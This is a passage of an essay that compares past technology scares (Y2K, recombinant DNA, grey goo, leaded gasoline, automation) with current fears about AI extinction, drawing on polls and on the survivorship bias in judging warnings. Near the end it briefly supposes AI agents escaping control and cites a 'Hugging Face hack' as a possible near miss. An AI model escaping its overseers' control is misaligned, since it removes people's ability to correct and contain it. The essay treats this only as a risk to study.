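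Other answers were less reassuring. In July, CBS News (1999) found that just over half of Americans thought the Y2K bug would not be fixed in time, although half had been hopeful in January. Gallup's November question offered "minor problems" as an answer, and 71% chose it. Its December question asked only how likely major problems in the United States were, and four days before the new year, 37% said they were at least somewhat likely. Different polls on extinction by AI show a similar gap. Answers also depended on prompting. In November, 23% of people said they would stockpile food when Gallup asked an open question about their plans, but 40% said they would stockpile food and water when an interviewer suggested it.

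Y2K caused few problems, and at first most people credited the repairs. In CBS News' *Poll* (2000), taken on 2 January, 63% thought time and effort had prevented trouble, while 32% thought the problem had never been serious. By January 2024, 68% of Americans aged 30 and over told YouGov that Y2K had been an exaggerated problem that wasted time and resources, and only 14% called it a serious problem that people had managed well. The two polls asked different questions, and some of the 2024 respondents had been small children in 1999, but those differences can hardly explain such a large reversal. In the 2024 poll, 72% also recalled that most other people had been concerned, but only 32% recalled being concerned themselves.

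The year 2000 computer bug was a real danger, and repairs removed most of it. Some faulty systems still failed. A laboratory in Sheffield, England, gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong results from a screening test for Down's syndrome because its computer miscalculated their ages. Countries that did relatively little, such as Italy, also had few serious failures, so other countries probably wasted some of the money they spent. But the countries that did little also benefited from software that companies had repaired for customers everywhere.

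### When the danger was small or never arrived

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining genetic material from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg of Stanford planned to use the technique with a monkey virus that caused tumors in hamsters. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, telephoned to object that the work might put the virus's genes into bacteria of a kind that lives in the human gut. Pollack called the situation in biology a "pre-Hiroshima condition", according to Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*. Scientists later stopped some experiments voluntarily, and in February 1975 about 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar in California and agreed on terms for resuming them.

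Newspapers that had paid little attention to the subject ran frightening headlines, although the biologists thought they had calmed the public, and Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings two months later. Time's *Doomsday* quotes a critic's joke that "the incendiaries formed their own fire brigade". Towns, states and Congress debated restrictions for about five years. Distillations reports that by 1977 Berg was calling the experience "nightmarish and disastrous" in a letter to a senator.

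Pollsters collected little evidence at the height of this dispute, so nobody can say how frightened the public was, and press coverage may have been a poor guide. Even in the later 1980s, 39% of Americans in a poll for a drug company had not heard of genetic engineering, according to Agres's *U.S. Doesn't Know Beans About Genes*. In a survey by the Office of Technology Assessment (1987), an agency that advised Congress, 24% both objected to interfering with nature and thought people would be better off not knowing how to alter cells. Two decades later, opinion of medical biotechnology in North America and Europe was broadly favorable, according to *Public Attitudes About Specific S&T-Related Issues*.

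The scientists relaxed mainly because they could test the danger. In the late 1970s, American government researchers put the DNA of a mouse tumor virus into bacteria and found it far less infectious to mice than the virus itself. The rules then became looser step by step. The danger had probably been small all along, but the biologists didn't know that in 1975, and the precautions gave them time to find out.

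The fear of "grey goo" was shorter-lived. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler, who promoted the idea of building machines from single molecules, warned that machines able to copy themselves might consume all living things. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, repeated the warning to a large audience in *Wired* in 2000. The Nobel laureate Richard Smalley argued that chemistry made such machines impossible, and told Drexler in 2003 that he and his circle had "scared our children". The following year Drexler said he wished he had never used the term "grey goo".

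Most of the public was unaware of the argument. In a 2004 survey for the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, 29% of Britons had heard of nanotechnology and only 19% could offer any definition. Of those who could, 68% thought it would improve life and 4% thought it would make life worse. Regulators focused on whether tiny particles were poisonous. Nobody built a machine of the kind Drexler feared, so his warning was never tested. Bostrom had ranked such machines above superintelligence in his 2002 list of threats.

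### Which cases people remember

People seldom call a warning a panic if the predicted harm occurred. In 1925 American health experts warned that lead in gasoline would slowly poison the public. The government allowed leaded gasoline anyway, the controversy died down, and the fuel harmed children for another half-century. Lists of technology panics leave this case out, so a skeptic who takes examples from them will conclude that warnings are almost always wrong.

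In 2007 Steffen Foss Hansen and colleagues examined 88 cases that critics had described as false alarms about health or the environment. They found only four in which the authorities had clearly regulated something harmless. Many of the others involved real risks or questions that scientists had not settled. Because the cases came from critics' complaints rather than a complete record of warnings, they can't show how often warnings are right. A fairer test would follow every warning in a set recorded before the outcomes were known. Nobody seems to have done this for warnings of catastrophe from technology.

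Extinction makes the problem much worse, because no historian could survive to record it. Imagine 1,000 worlds that each develop five technologies, every one with a 10% chance of killing everyone. The share that survive all five is

0.9⁵ = 0.59.

Historians in about 590 worlds could then truthfully write that all five alarms had passed without disaster, as could historians in all 1,000 worlds where the technologies were perfectly safe. By the usual way of weighing evidence, survival favors the safe worlds by only 1,000 to 590. Some philosophers think survival is no evidence at all, because nobody could have observed the alternative.

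Even without this difficulty, five cases would be too few. If the cases were independent and the chance of disaster were the same each time, five good outcomes in a row would rule out only chances above 45% at the usual 95% confidence level.

Near misses are more informative because people survive to study them. In 1983 a Soviet computer reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Anyone who counts only nuclear wars will think the past was safer than it was. Grey goo has had no near misses because no one built the machines. Whether AI has had a near miss depends on how people interpret the Hugging Face hack.

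### Where AI fits

Fears about AI most closely resemble earlier fears about automation when they concern jobs. Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, predicted that machines would be able to do any human work within 20 years. The United States had only about 16,000 computers in the mid-1960s. Yet Simon dismissed mass unemployment as a "bogeyman", because he expected people to find uses for greater wealth. Predicting what machines can do is evidently a different problem from predicting what will happen to workers.

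Gallup had always found that fear of losing a job to technology was more common among workers without degrees. But Lydia Saad of Gallup told Marketplace (2023) that a recent increase in this fear was almost entirely among college graduates, and she attributed it to ChatGPT.

Research on the belief that new things corrupt the young suggests that personal experience with a technology makes people less suspicious of it (*What I didn't grow up with is dangerous*). Concern about Y2K also fell as awareness rose. AI use, however, has grown without a matching fall in concern, and young adults have become more worried while using it heavily. Everyone could see the result of Y2K once its deadline passed, but superintelligence has no deadline, so a year without disaster will not settle the argument about it.

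Builders have warned about their own work before. Physicists warned about the bomb, biologists about recombinant DNA and programmers about Y2K. But it is new for the heads of large companies to compete to improve their main product while warning that it could kill everyone. In 1955, by contrast, the head of U.S. Steel called fears of automation "just plain silly". The Asilomar biologists stopped the experiments they were worried about, though they had much less money at stake than AI companies do. Frontier AI labs have paused some testing and delayed a model by weeks, but they have not stopped development.

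The danger from AI is also harder to test. The biologists could infect mice with a weakened form of what they feared, and programmers could set a computer's clock forward to 1 January 2000. AI researchers can test current models for dangerous behavior, but they can't be sure the results will hold for much more capable systems.

### Two readings of the same history

A skeptic can point out that intelligent, well-informed people have repeatedly predicted upheaval from technology and been wrong about its size, its speed or both. Wiener knew more about machines than almost anyone alive at the time, and Drexler had himself conceived of the danger he warned about, but neither reliably forecast the effects of the technology he knew so well. Alarm can also lead to unnecessary repairs and delay research. More than a century of evidence supports the skeptic's argument about jobs. The argument is much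 weaker for extinction, because people looking back would see an unbroken record of survival whether or not the risks had been high.

A worried observer would notice that the good outcome in these cases often took work. Engineers repaired the computers, governments negotiated treaties, and biologists paused until they knew more. The public lost interest in automation too early, and the workers the commission had worried about went largely unprotected. On this view, a fall in concern about AI would be reassuring only if someone could say what had made the technology safer.

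Any outcome can be made to fit the worried reading, because its supporters can say that the warning was right if disaster comes and that the precautions worked if it does not. Y2K allowed a better test, since investigators could compare repaired systems with neglected ones. Supporters of an AI precaution could similarly state beforehand what they expect to go wrong without it, then compare companies or countries that adopt it with those that do not. That would work for fraud, hacking and escaped agents, which happen often enough to count, but not for an event that can happen only once.
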